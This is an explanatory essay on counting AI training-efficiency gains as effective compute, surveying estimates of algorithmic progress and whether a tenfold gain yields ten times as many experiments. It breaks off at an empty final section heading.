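# Training-efficiency gains as added effective compute: how many more experiments does each tenfold gain buy?

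## What does it mean to count an efficiency gain as extra compute?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence use effective compute to put two sources of progress on one scale. AI models improve partly because developers train them with more computation, and partly because they find methods that get more out of each unit of it. If a new method achieves with one month of computing what an older method achieved with ten, forecasters treat a laboratory that has the new method as if it owned ten times as many chips. The measure took roughly its present form in 2020. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in a widely read essay, *Situational Awareness*, that a tenfold gain in training efficiency also gives a laboratory ten times more effective compute for experiments, which can turn up the next gain. Whether that follows depends on what the extra compute consists of, since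 the laboratory has the same number of chips as before.

### Compute, loss and the scaling curve

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers.

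An outsider can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time, and the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* does this for AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on two consumer graphics cards for five to six days. At a third of peak speed, that comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. For language models, a simpler estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) also uses this formula. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten million times as much as AlexNet.

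A language model's performance can be measured by its loss. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did come next, taken over text it has not seen before. A lower loss is better. A model that was certain of every correct token would have a loss of zero, and one that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure, and his *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's own figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, says these figures cover 13 models, all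 scored on one sample of OpenAI's code. The figures are log-perplexities, which are the same as losses. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives approximate values of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later, unnamed model.

Take one training method, use it to build models of many sizes, and plot loss against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis so that each equal step to the right means ten times more. The points fall close to a smooth, declining curve. The formula that Ho and colleagues start from has this shape:

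L = L₀ + a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ

L is the loss, and L₀ is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and a finite dataset, and they shrink as N and D grow.

Now someone finds a better method: a different way to encode word order, say, or a filter that throws out useless training text. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, draws the result in an essay on software progress as the whole curve sliding to the left. Anyone who wants the old level of performance can have it for less compute, and anyone who spends the old amount of compute gets a better model. The efficiency gain is the length of that slide, the factor by which the new method cuts the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance. In symbols, with A for the gain:

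L_new(C) = L_old(A × C)

A run of size C with the new method reaches the same loss as a run A times larger with the old method.

### Counting in orders of magnitude

Effective compute, E, is the quantity inside the right-hand bracket:

E = A × C

C is physical compute, the operations that chips carry out. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and its methods have become ten times as efficient since the baseline year. Its effective compute, E, is 10²⁶ FLOP, because producing an equally good model with the old method would have taken that much. The laboratory never performed the other 9 × 10²⁵ operations, but it would have had to buy more chips and perform them if it had kept the old method. Epoch AI's summary of the Ho paper calls this "the equivalent increase in scale" that would give the same performance without innovation.

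Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so a factor of 100 is 2 OOMs and a factor of about 3 is half an OOM. In OOMs, the example becomes 25 + 1 = 26. A laboratory that buys ten times as many chips and finds two separate threefold efficiency improvements gains 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 OOMs of effective compute, half of it from hardware.

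That sum is only safe if the two improvements don't overlap. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, warn that gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict. They found a total gain of 44-fold in image classification between 2012 and 2019. But the inventors of batch normalisation, one of the improvements included in that total, had reported a 14-fold saving from it alone, and Hernandez and Brown credit another, sparser connections, with at least 4.3-fold. Multiplied together, those two give 60-fold, which already exceeds the total. The 14-fold figure was measured at a different accuracy target, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is a reason to prefer one measurement of a whole package to a sum over its parts.

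### From image classifiers to language models

Computer scientists have long judged algorithms by fixing the problem and counting the steps. Machine-learning papers mostly reported new record scores without accounting for the compute needed to reach them. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, fixed the score at AlexNet's result on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They retrained later models from public code, stopped each one when it matched that score, and counted the FLOP. EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half the arithmetic per pass.

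In a passage they describe as more speculative than the rest, they also estimated the growth in effective compute. The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in physical compute between 2012 and 2018, and multiplying this by the 25-fold efficiency gain over the same years gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They were comparing against someone who scales up a 2012 model by adding compute, parameters, data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

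OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the post that accompanied the paper, compares efficiency gains to inflation. Like a dollar, a unit of compute changes in value over time, but it gains value, so a unit in 2019 is worth more than one in 2012. The post also makes an early, milder version of Aschenbrenner's claim, that efficiency gains let researchers run more experiments for the same time and money, and so speed up research in a way "somewhat analogous to having more compute".

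Ho and colleagues carried the method over to language models. Retraining a decade of them was out of the question, so they collected published results for about 231 models and fitted a version of the scaling law in which parameters and data become worth more each year:

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ a reference year and g the yearly rate of improvement. Data is adjusted in the same way, at its own rate, and the two together give effective compute. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. From 2014 to 2023, that trend gives a gain of about 22,000. Physical compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. In orders of magnitude, that is 4.3 + 6 = 10.3. Nobody has observed a gain of 22,000 directly. The figure comes from compounding the trend over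 nine years, and Ho and colleagues point out that their dataset contains no gain of even 10,000 between an old model and a new one.

Their method also can't distinguish a better algorithm from better training text, since either one lowers the loss for the same N and D. The combined gain is usually called "algorithmic progress", but Epoch AI's essay calls that name a misnomer and suggests that most of the gain probably comes from data. One of its examples is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of BERT's training compute. That is a gain of about 1.5 OOMs, but it doesn't count the compute needed to train BERT first.

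### What has to stay fixed

A figure for effective compute means little without its baseline. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 7.5 million starts from 2012, while Ho and colleagues' figure of 22 billion starts from 2014 and covers different tasks, so the two can't be meaningfully compared. The old method must also be able to do the task with a conceivable amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown note that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing program, to AlphaGo's level at Go might have taken at least a thousand times more compute. With brute-force search as the baseline, the ratio becomes astronomical. In such cases they advise looking at the whole scaling curve, because a single number is no longer informative.

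The performance target must also stay fixed, because small changes in it can substantially change the measured gain. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through its images but had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if training had stopped there, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold.

Switching the measure from loss to test scores matters more. Developers do much of their work after the first, predictive stage of training, for instance by rewarding a model for correct solutions, and the base model's loss does not reflect that work. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov compared open-weight models, whose parameters are publicly downloadable, that had base models of equal perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the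 best open-weight models. Measuring efficiency at fixed loss therefore misses some of the gains that show up at fixed test scores.

Finally, A is a single number only if the old and new curves are parallel. If the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with the size of the run, so "a tenfold gain" has to be stated for a particular run size, such as 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Aschenbrenner's claim

In the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), "From GPT-4 to AGI", Aschenbrenner counts the orders of magnitude (OOMs) between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He estimates that physical compute grew by 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs, and that efficiency gains added 1 to 2 more, for a total of 4.5 to 6. He treats "unhobbling" as a separate category, covering changes that release abilities a model already has, such as giving it tools or letting it reason step by step. Kannegieter (2024), writing in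 Lawfare, thought that the work's assumptions, most of which concern trends in effective compute, needed more scrutiny.

The claim about experiments comes in the next chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*. Aschenbrenner imagines AI systems doing the work of perhaps 100 million human researchers and compressing a decade of efficiency gains into a year. He raises the objection that automation multiplies research effort but not experiment compute (computation spent on testing ideas), so the automated researchers might sit idle waiting for their jobs to finish. He considers this probably the most important bottleneck. The best version of the objection he had heard came from his friend James Bradbury, who argued that tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner replies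 that many of them worked on other problems and that the rest have no access to the laboratories' knowledge.

He suggests several ways to ease the bottleneck. Researchers can test ideas in small runs and extrapolate to larger ones. Fewer bugs and better-chosen experiments could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. Better intuition would make some experiments unnecessary. Automated researchers can also run more experiments as they find efficiencies: "every OOM [order of magnitude] of training efficiency gains they find", he writes, "will give them an OOM more of effective compute to run experiments on."

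The sentence is a generalisation, and the examples before it mostly concern inference, the running of a finished model, rather than training. One is a nearly thousandfold fall in two years in the cost of reaching a given score on a mathematics test. Aschenbrenner grants in the opening chapter that inference gains may not correspond to training gains. His forecast, that a million times more research effort would speed up progress about tenfold, does not depend on this sentence alone, because he also offers the other savings as support. But avoiding bugs saves compute only until the bugs are gone, whereas an efficiency gain that frees compute for the experiments behind the next gain could in principle keep repeating.

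The benefit of a tenfold efficiency gain depends on how the laboratory uses it. Suppose a laboratory has 10²⁶ FLOP, just enough to train one model of a certain quality, and then finds such a gain.

| Use of the gain | Runs | Physical compute per run | Effective compute per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model for less | 1 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| A better model for the same compute | 1 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
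| More runs at the old quality | 10 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Somewhat more runs, somewhat better | about 3 | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Effective compute can be divided in other ways too. Aschenbrenner suggests using one OOM out of five to finish a large training run in days instead of months. For AI systems already at work, Redwood Research guesses in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that an OOM might go into a combination of three times as many copies, 25% more speed and a sizeable rise in ability.

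Unlike a chip, a training method can be used in many runs at once, so a laboratory can apply it to both its largest training run and its experiments in the same week. Within any one compute budget, however, a tenfold gain can go toward one better model, ten repeat runs or a compromise between them, but not all three. Each option totals about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, spread over one to ten runs.

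## How large are the gains, and how well are they known?

The value of a tenfold gain depends partly on how often one occurs. In a 2026 essay on software progress for Epoch AI, Anson Ho collected the published estimates of efficiency gains for language models. Including error bars, these range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. A tenfold gain would take 24 years at the lowest rate and less than five months at the highest. Most of the central estimates are several-fold a year, but they come from limited data and don't all measure the same thing.

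### Tracking a threshold

The most direct way to measure the gain is to pick a level of performance and plot, over time, the least training compute any model has needed to reach it so far. If the first model to reach that level used 10²³ FLOP and another used 2 × 10²² FLOP a year later, the gain is fivefold a year.

This takes three facts about every model: its training compute, its score on a common test and its release date. Only the date is easy to find. Developers often keep their compute secret, and tests soon stop being useful, because once most models answer nearly everything correctly the scores no longer separate them. A threshold line may therefore be based on only a handful of models, and two that came out close together can badly distort it. Ho's example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and which performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute.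 The two companies had probably differed in efficiency all along, but a trend drawn through these two models would show a fivefold gain in one month, which compounds to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

The estimated gain also depends on the performance threshold chosen. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues tracked the compute needed to match three older language models. It halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and every 6.9 months for Gopher. For image classifiers, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* suggests that the choice of threshold could change the estimate by around a factor of ten. Early models could reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. They might have needed enormous amounts of compute to reach a hard one, in which case almost all of the improvement is attributed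 to algorithms.

### Fitting a statistical model

The alternative is to use every model in the dataset, whatever level of performance it reached. The researcher fits a formula in which performance depends on compute and on the date. The date term captures any improvement that the growth in compute can't explain. If a year of progress lowers the loss as much as tripling the compute would, the gain is threefold a year.

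This avoids having to find models of equal ability, but the estimate is only as reliable as the formula. The effects of compute and date are also hard to separate, since newer models usually have both more compute and better methods. Similarly, Ho and colleagues could not establish whether developers had become better at using parameters or at using data, because the combined gain differed significantly from zero but neither separate rate did.

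That combined gain is still the usual historical baseline. Ho and colleagues estimated it from more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, using two collections of Wikipedia articles and an older collection, Penn Treebank. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months. The usual figure of about eight months equals a 2.8-fold gain per year.

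The paper's preprint gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, or between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. The version Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or between 64-fold and 1.5-fold a year. A 90% interval would normally be narrower than a 95% one, so the published estimate is considerably less certain, although its central value is the same. Ho attributes the change to updated data.

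An average over eleven years may also hide changes in pace. Ho and colleagues looked for a one-time speed-up by splitting their data at each year from 2016 to 2020. Only the 2017 split showed a pronounced difference, and they had too little data to detect a modest one. Their data end in 2023, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

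### Laboratories of unequal skill

In Ho and colleagues' formula, methods improve only with the calendar, which means that every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this is hard to believe and could push the estimate a long way in either direction. Whitfill simplifies the problem to one input, training data:

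ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

L is the loss, B a constant, D the amount of data and Y the year. β measures how much the loss falls with more data, and β_year how much it falls with a year of progress, so the rate of progress is β_year/β. The last term, ε, is how far a laboratory's skill is above or below the average for its year. Ho and colleagues' formula has no such term.

Leaving skill out of the fit would do no harm if it were unrelated to the amount of data. But laboratories decide how much to train after they have seen how good their methods are. If the most skilful laboratories also gather the most data, β includes some of the effect of skill and comes out too high, so progress looks slower than it was. If skilful laboratories instead stop at a modest dataset because it is enough to beat their rivals, β comes out too low and progress looks too fast. Whitfill simulated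 both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. The fit returned 16.5% when the correlation between skill and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The sizes of these errors depend on how much skill varies, which Whitfill had to assume.

There is some evidence for the second case. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, so that skill can't affect the result, give a β of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. If selection explains the whole difference, Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, and a halving time of eight months would become six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate. Ho and colleagues had suggested instead that their figure was low because most of their models fall in a range of compute where steep and shallow scaling curves look much the same. Even so, Ho calls the selection objection "potentially quite a devastating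 rebuttal" in a 2026 essay.

### Newer estimates

One remedy is to measure the benefit of extra compute only among models that share a recipe. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this after placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. Their formula is short:

C = k ln F + b

A model's capability score is taken to be C = k ln(F) + b, where F is its training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models trained using the same recipe, k averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods therefore had the same effect each year as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

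Because k is the denominator of an exponent, a small error in it greatly changes the estimated gain. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a gain of fourfold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and twentyfold. With statistical error included, the estimates across the three families range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it, so much of the answer depends on twelve models from one company.

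Ho's best guess in the 2026 essay is a gain of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. He reasons that different methods all allow for several-fold gains, that companies report similar numbers, and that individual comparisons support this. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Comparing models on that exam gives a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his estimate might change from one day to the next.

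The tenfold guess also covers more than the older eight-month figure. It includes post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, which pretraining loss does not reflect, as Anthropic's chief science officer also notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The evidence on post-training is sparse. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a one-off gain of roughly tenfold on science and mathematics tests, but developers disclose too little about their post-training compute for anyone to work out a yearly trend.

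The companies themselves are better placed to measure the gains. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought describes how they probably do it in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). In his invented example, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It finds from the scaling curve for its 2025 methods that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to do as well, so the gain is about threefold. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from calculations like this one, which also count any extra advantage the new methods have at the larger scale.

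### Catching up with the leaders

Some of the fastest estimates instead measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed for an ability falls after someone has already achieved it. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, for models released from 2023 to 2025. Scher set a threshold at every five points on the index and drew a trend line for the compute needed to reach each one. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold in a weighted average of the lines, with weights Scher chose by judgement.

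The estimates for individual capability levels vary widely. The compute needed to score 45 points fell 30,000-fold a year, and the compute needed to score 50 points fell 2.1-fold a year, measured between two models released five weeks apart. One commenter took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable and attributed it to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using more compute. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter conceded that these models were not the main cause. Other objections still applied. Later models may be better tuned to the tests, and reasoning models use more compute when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. Overall, Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year,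 with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold. The commenter's own forecast for one capability level implied a fall of about 13-fold.

Unlike leaders, followers know that a capability can be achieved, and sometimes how. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, as was done for DistilBERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability, but it gives the leader no direct way to surpass its own best model. Ho notes that if a laboratory's largest training run used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation may let it match that model with less compute, but won't give it a better model for another 10²⁵ FLOP.

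The two rates also measure different things. Catch-up measures how far researchers can scale new methods down and still match an old model. Progress at the frontier measures how far they would have had to scale old methods up to match a new one. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises the question of which is larger. The rates are equal if the scaling curves are parallel, but may differ otherwise. Progress at the frontier is also harder to observe, because hardly anyone spends a lot of money training a model with outdated methods. Researchers have to train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

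A leading laboratory needs progress at the frontier if its own discoveries are to provide the effective compute for new experiments. Scher's 16-fold and 60-fold figures are poor estimates of that progress, and he presents them only as catch-up rates.

### What the gains consist of

Steven Byrnes doubts that LLM algorithmic progress follows anything like a steady exponential. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) tries to list the inventions and add up their effects. Byrnes warns readers that he has never trained a large language model, but an inventory is a useful check on a trend line.

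Byrnes says the Transformer, the network design that took over language modelling in 2017 and 2018, made a huge difference, as did choosing good training settings for it. He credits other improvements to the learning algorithm with a total gain of less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The largest gain, 2-fold to 3-fold, comes from mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token. Five smaller refinements together give less than 1.5-fold, and Byrnes allows another 2-fold for tricks not on the list. Most of these numbers come from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, who also argue that much of the measured progress comes from using a few older inventions at ever larger scale.

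The remaining categories are harder to express as one number. Byrnes thinks methods for handling long texts are probably very important but can't say how important. Tuning software to particular chips saves a lot of money, but the savings are limited because no chip can run faster than its peak speed. Better data matters, by an unknown amount. Training models to reason or to handle images gives them new abilities, and Byrnes does not try to count these as efficiency.

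This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about fourfold a year, which would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some of the improvement twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger cluster runs at 40% of its peak speed, where the old one ran at 60%. Engineers then get it back to 60%. Someone might record a 1.5-fold efficiency gain and also count the new chips in full, although the growth in hardware already accounts for the whole increase in computation. Byrnes is unsure what Amodei meant, and fourfold may have described only the most recent year.

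As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small training project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes suggests that 6-fold of this might come from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning and 8-fold from data. All but the hardware figure are guesses. If they are about right, only the gains from algorithms and data would reduce the FLOP needed, by 40-fold in total, or 1.7-fold a year.

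In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han ran experiments to separate the gains due to data from those due to algorithms. They chose a published model recipe (the network design and training settings) and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

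Patel and Han then trained models with old recipes on new data and with new recipes on old data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. They compared the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, because losses are not comparable between models trained on different kinds of text. The scores were noisy, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data raised training efficiency 12-fold, and six years of improvements in model recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains hardly depended on each other. Patel and Han's model of the test score, which adds one contribution from the recipe to one from the data, explained 88% of the variation. If the efficiency gains also multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. That yearly rate is close to the one implied by Byrnes's guesses for nanochat and far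 below Ho's tenfold a year, which would compound to a millionfold over six years. Part of the gap must come from post-training, unpublished methods and large scale, all of which the experiment leaves out (a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP is a millionth the size of one of 10²⁵).

Scale could change the split too. Small models have little capacity, so filtering low-quality text out of their training data helps them a lot. Large models may do better with more text of lower average quality, because strict filtering leaves so little that developers have to train on it dozens of times. Patel and Han also raise the possibility that useful text will run short. If artificial text can't replace it, the largest source of gains in their experiment would run out, though they have no particular reason to expect this. On the other hand, they cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data are the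 kind that automated researchers could find simply by training on different datasets and comparing the results.

Patel and Han argue that research on models contributed mainly by making larger runs possible. As runs grow, training becomes unstable, memory fills up and chips spend their time waiting for one another. Mixture of experts, FlashAttention (a faster way to carry out one of a Transformer's main operations) and more careful initial settings eased these problems. Such work can be very valuable to a laboratory with a bigger cluster to fill. In the accounting of effective compute, though, much of its value appears as growth in physical compute, and a technique that only keeps a giant run from failing does not reduce the compute a small experiment needs.

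### How long is the wait for a tenfold gain?

If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a tenfold gain takes 12/log₁₀(g) months. If the rate is given as the time it takes for the required compute to halve, a tenfold gain takes 3.32 halving times, because 2^3.32 is about 10.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Months per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 8-month halving | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 27 |
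| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Test scores of frontier models | 6-fold | 15 |
| Epoch AI, low end of 80% range | All training | 2-fold | 40 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10-fold | 12 |
| Epoch AI, high end of 80% range | All training | 50-fold | 7 |
| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 10 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 7 |
| Patel and Han, data and models together | Small pretraining runs, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 44 |
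| Byrnes, learning algorithm only | Since 2018, beyond the Transformer and its settings | 1.3-fold | 105 |

If training efficiency improves 10-fold a year, in line with Ho's best guess, the next order of magnitude takes 12 months. At 50-fold a year it would arrive only five months sooner, but at 2-fold it would arrive 28 months later. In this range, a forecaster who assumes 10-fold a year could therefore be off by much more if progress is slower than expected than if it is faster.

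## Does a tenfold gain buy ten times as many experiments?

A tenfold efficiency gain adds no chips to a laboratory, so it can add experiments only by making each one cheaper. The number of experiments a laboratory can run in a year is

n = B / c

where B is its experiment budget and c is the compute one experiment takes, both in physical FLOP. The gain leaves B alone. What happens to c depends on how good the models trained in the experiments have to be. Suppose methods become g times as efficient, while the effective compute that each experiment needs rises by a factor of h. Then c changes by a factor of h/g, and the laboratory can run g/h times as many experiments. Aschenbrenner's tenfold gain in effective compute means ten times as many experiments only if h is 1.

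A laboratory might use 10²⁶ FLOP a year on experiments and another 10²⁶ on its frontier run, the largest model it trains that year. It tests ideas in runs that each use 1% of the frontier run's compute, or 10²⁴ FLOP, so it can do 100 of them a year. Its researchers then find a tenfold efficiency gain, which is assumed for simplicity to work equally well in small and large runs.

| What the experiments hold fixed | Physical compute per experiment | Effective compute per experiment | Experiments a year |
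|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the gain) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 |
| Capability of the trained model | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 |
| Physical size of the run | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 100 |
| Share of the frontier run's effective compute (1%) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model of fixed capability | about 3 × 10²³ FLOP | not comparable | about 320 (range 100 to 1,000) |

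Tom Davidson uses the fixed-capability count in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). When algorithms become twice as efficient, he argues, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This count is right when a question requires only a certain level of competence. Suppose researchers want to know whether adding computer code to the training text improves reasoning. A very weak model will score at chance on a reasoning test regardless of its training text, so they need one that can answer at least some of the questions. If training such a model takes a tenth of the compute it used to, they can compare ten mixtures of text with the compute once needed to test one.

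Other experiments need a certain amount of physical hardware, however efficient the training method. For example, testing whether training stays stable across thousands of chips takes thousands of chips. After the gain, the laboratory can run no more of these tests than before, although each produces a better model, equivalent to one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using the old method.

Forecasters disagree on which count to use, even within one organisation. The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* keeps experiment compute constant and lets only research labour grow as software improves. It therefore leaves out the extra experiments that become possible when each one needs less compute.

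### The frontier moves too

Researchers at a leading laboratory mostly want to know what will improve their next big model, and an efficiency gain raises the effective compute of that model as well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, allow for this in an economic model of AI research. They define the number of near-frontier experiments, E, as

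E = x × K_res / K_train

K_res is the compute for research, K_train is the compute for training frontier models, and x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If K_res and K_train are equal, a laboratory can run one experiment when only full-size runs are informative (x = 1), and 1,000 when researchers can extrapolate from runs a thousandth of the size (x = 1,000). The laboratory in the table uses runs at 1% of full size, so its x is 100.

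In a footnote, Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms leave this ratio unchanged, because they raise effective research compute and effective training compute in the same proportion:

(10 × K_res) / (10 × K_train) = K_res / K_train

In the example, the frontier run's effective compute rises from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and 1% of the new figure is 10²⁵. With the new method, a run with 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute needs 10²⁴ physical FLOP, the same as an experiment needed before the gain.

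This objection damages Aschenbrenner's claim more than doubts about the size of the gains or the usefulness of extra experiments do. Someone who makes it can accept that a tenfold gain gives the laboratory ten times more effective compute for experiments and still deny that the laboratory can run any extra experiments. If experiments have to keep pace with the frontier, later gains cancel out in the same way, so no gain provides extra experiments to help produce the next. Estimates of how well research labour can replace compute also depend on what is counted. Whitfill and Wu find that labour replaces compute very well when they count raw compute and hardly at all when they count near-frontier experiments.

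Some evidence suggests that experiments grow as frontier models do. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (2024), AI researcher Sholto Douglas said that a pretraining team tries an idea at several scales before trusting it, because a change that helps small models can hurt large ones. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogued 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

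That suggests an answer between the two extremes. If experiments had stayed the same physical size, the compute needed to develop an innovation would have grown only if each innovation took more experiments. But the compute for frontier runs grew even faster, by about 3.2-fold a year on Aschenbrenner's figures. If the two trends cover comparable periods, developing an innovation therefore took a shrinking fraction of the compute for a frontier run.

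Davidson anticipates the objection and gives two answers. One is that researchers may be able to extrapolate from runs that are an ever smaller fraction of the frontier, which means a larger x in Whitfill and Wu's formula. If the laboratory in the example could learn as much from runs at 0.1% of the frontier as from runs at 1%, it could run 1,000 experiments. But the increase would come from better extrapolation, and the laboratory could have had it without any efficiency gain.

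Davidson also replies that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress would have slowed over the past ten years, and it hasn't. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that time, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run fell significantly.

A worldwide count of experiments may be misleading, though. Suppose a company used to spend $1 million on training a model and now spends $100 million. If its research budget grew at the same rate, it could still spend half as much on experiments as on the model, and still run 500 of them at 0.1% of the frontier scale. The worldwide number could fall while each leading company's number stayed the same. Davidson's argument is stronger if frontier runs have taken up a growing share of each company's compute. Whitfill and Wu could not test this because they had no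 yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that The Information, a technology news site, had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

### Freezing the frontier

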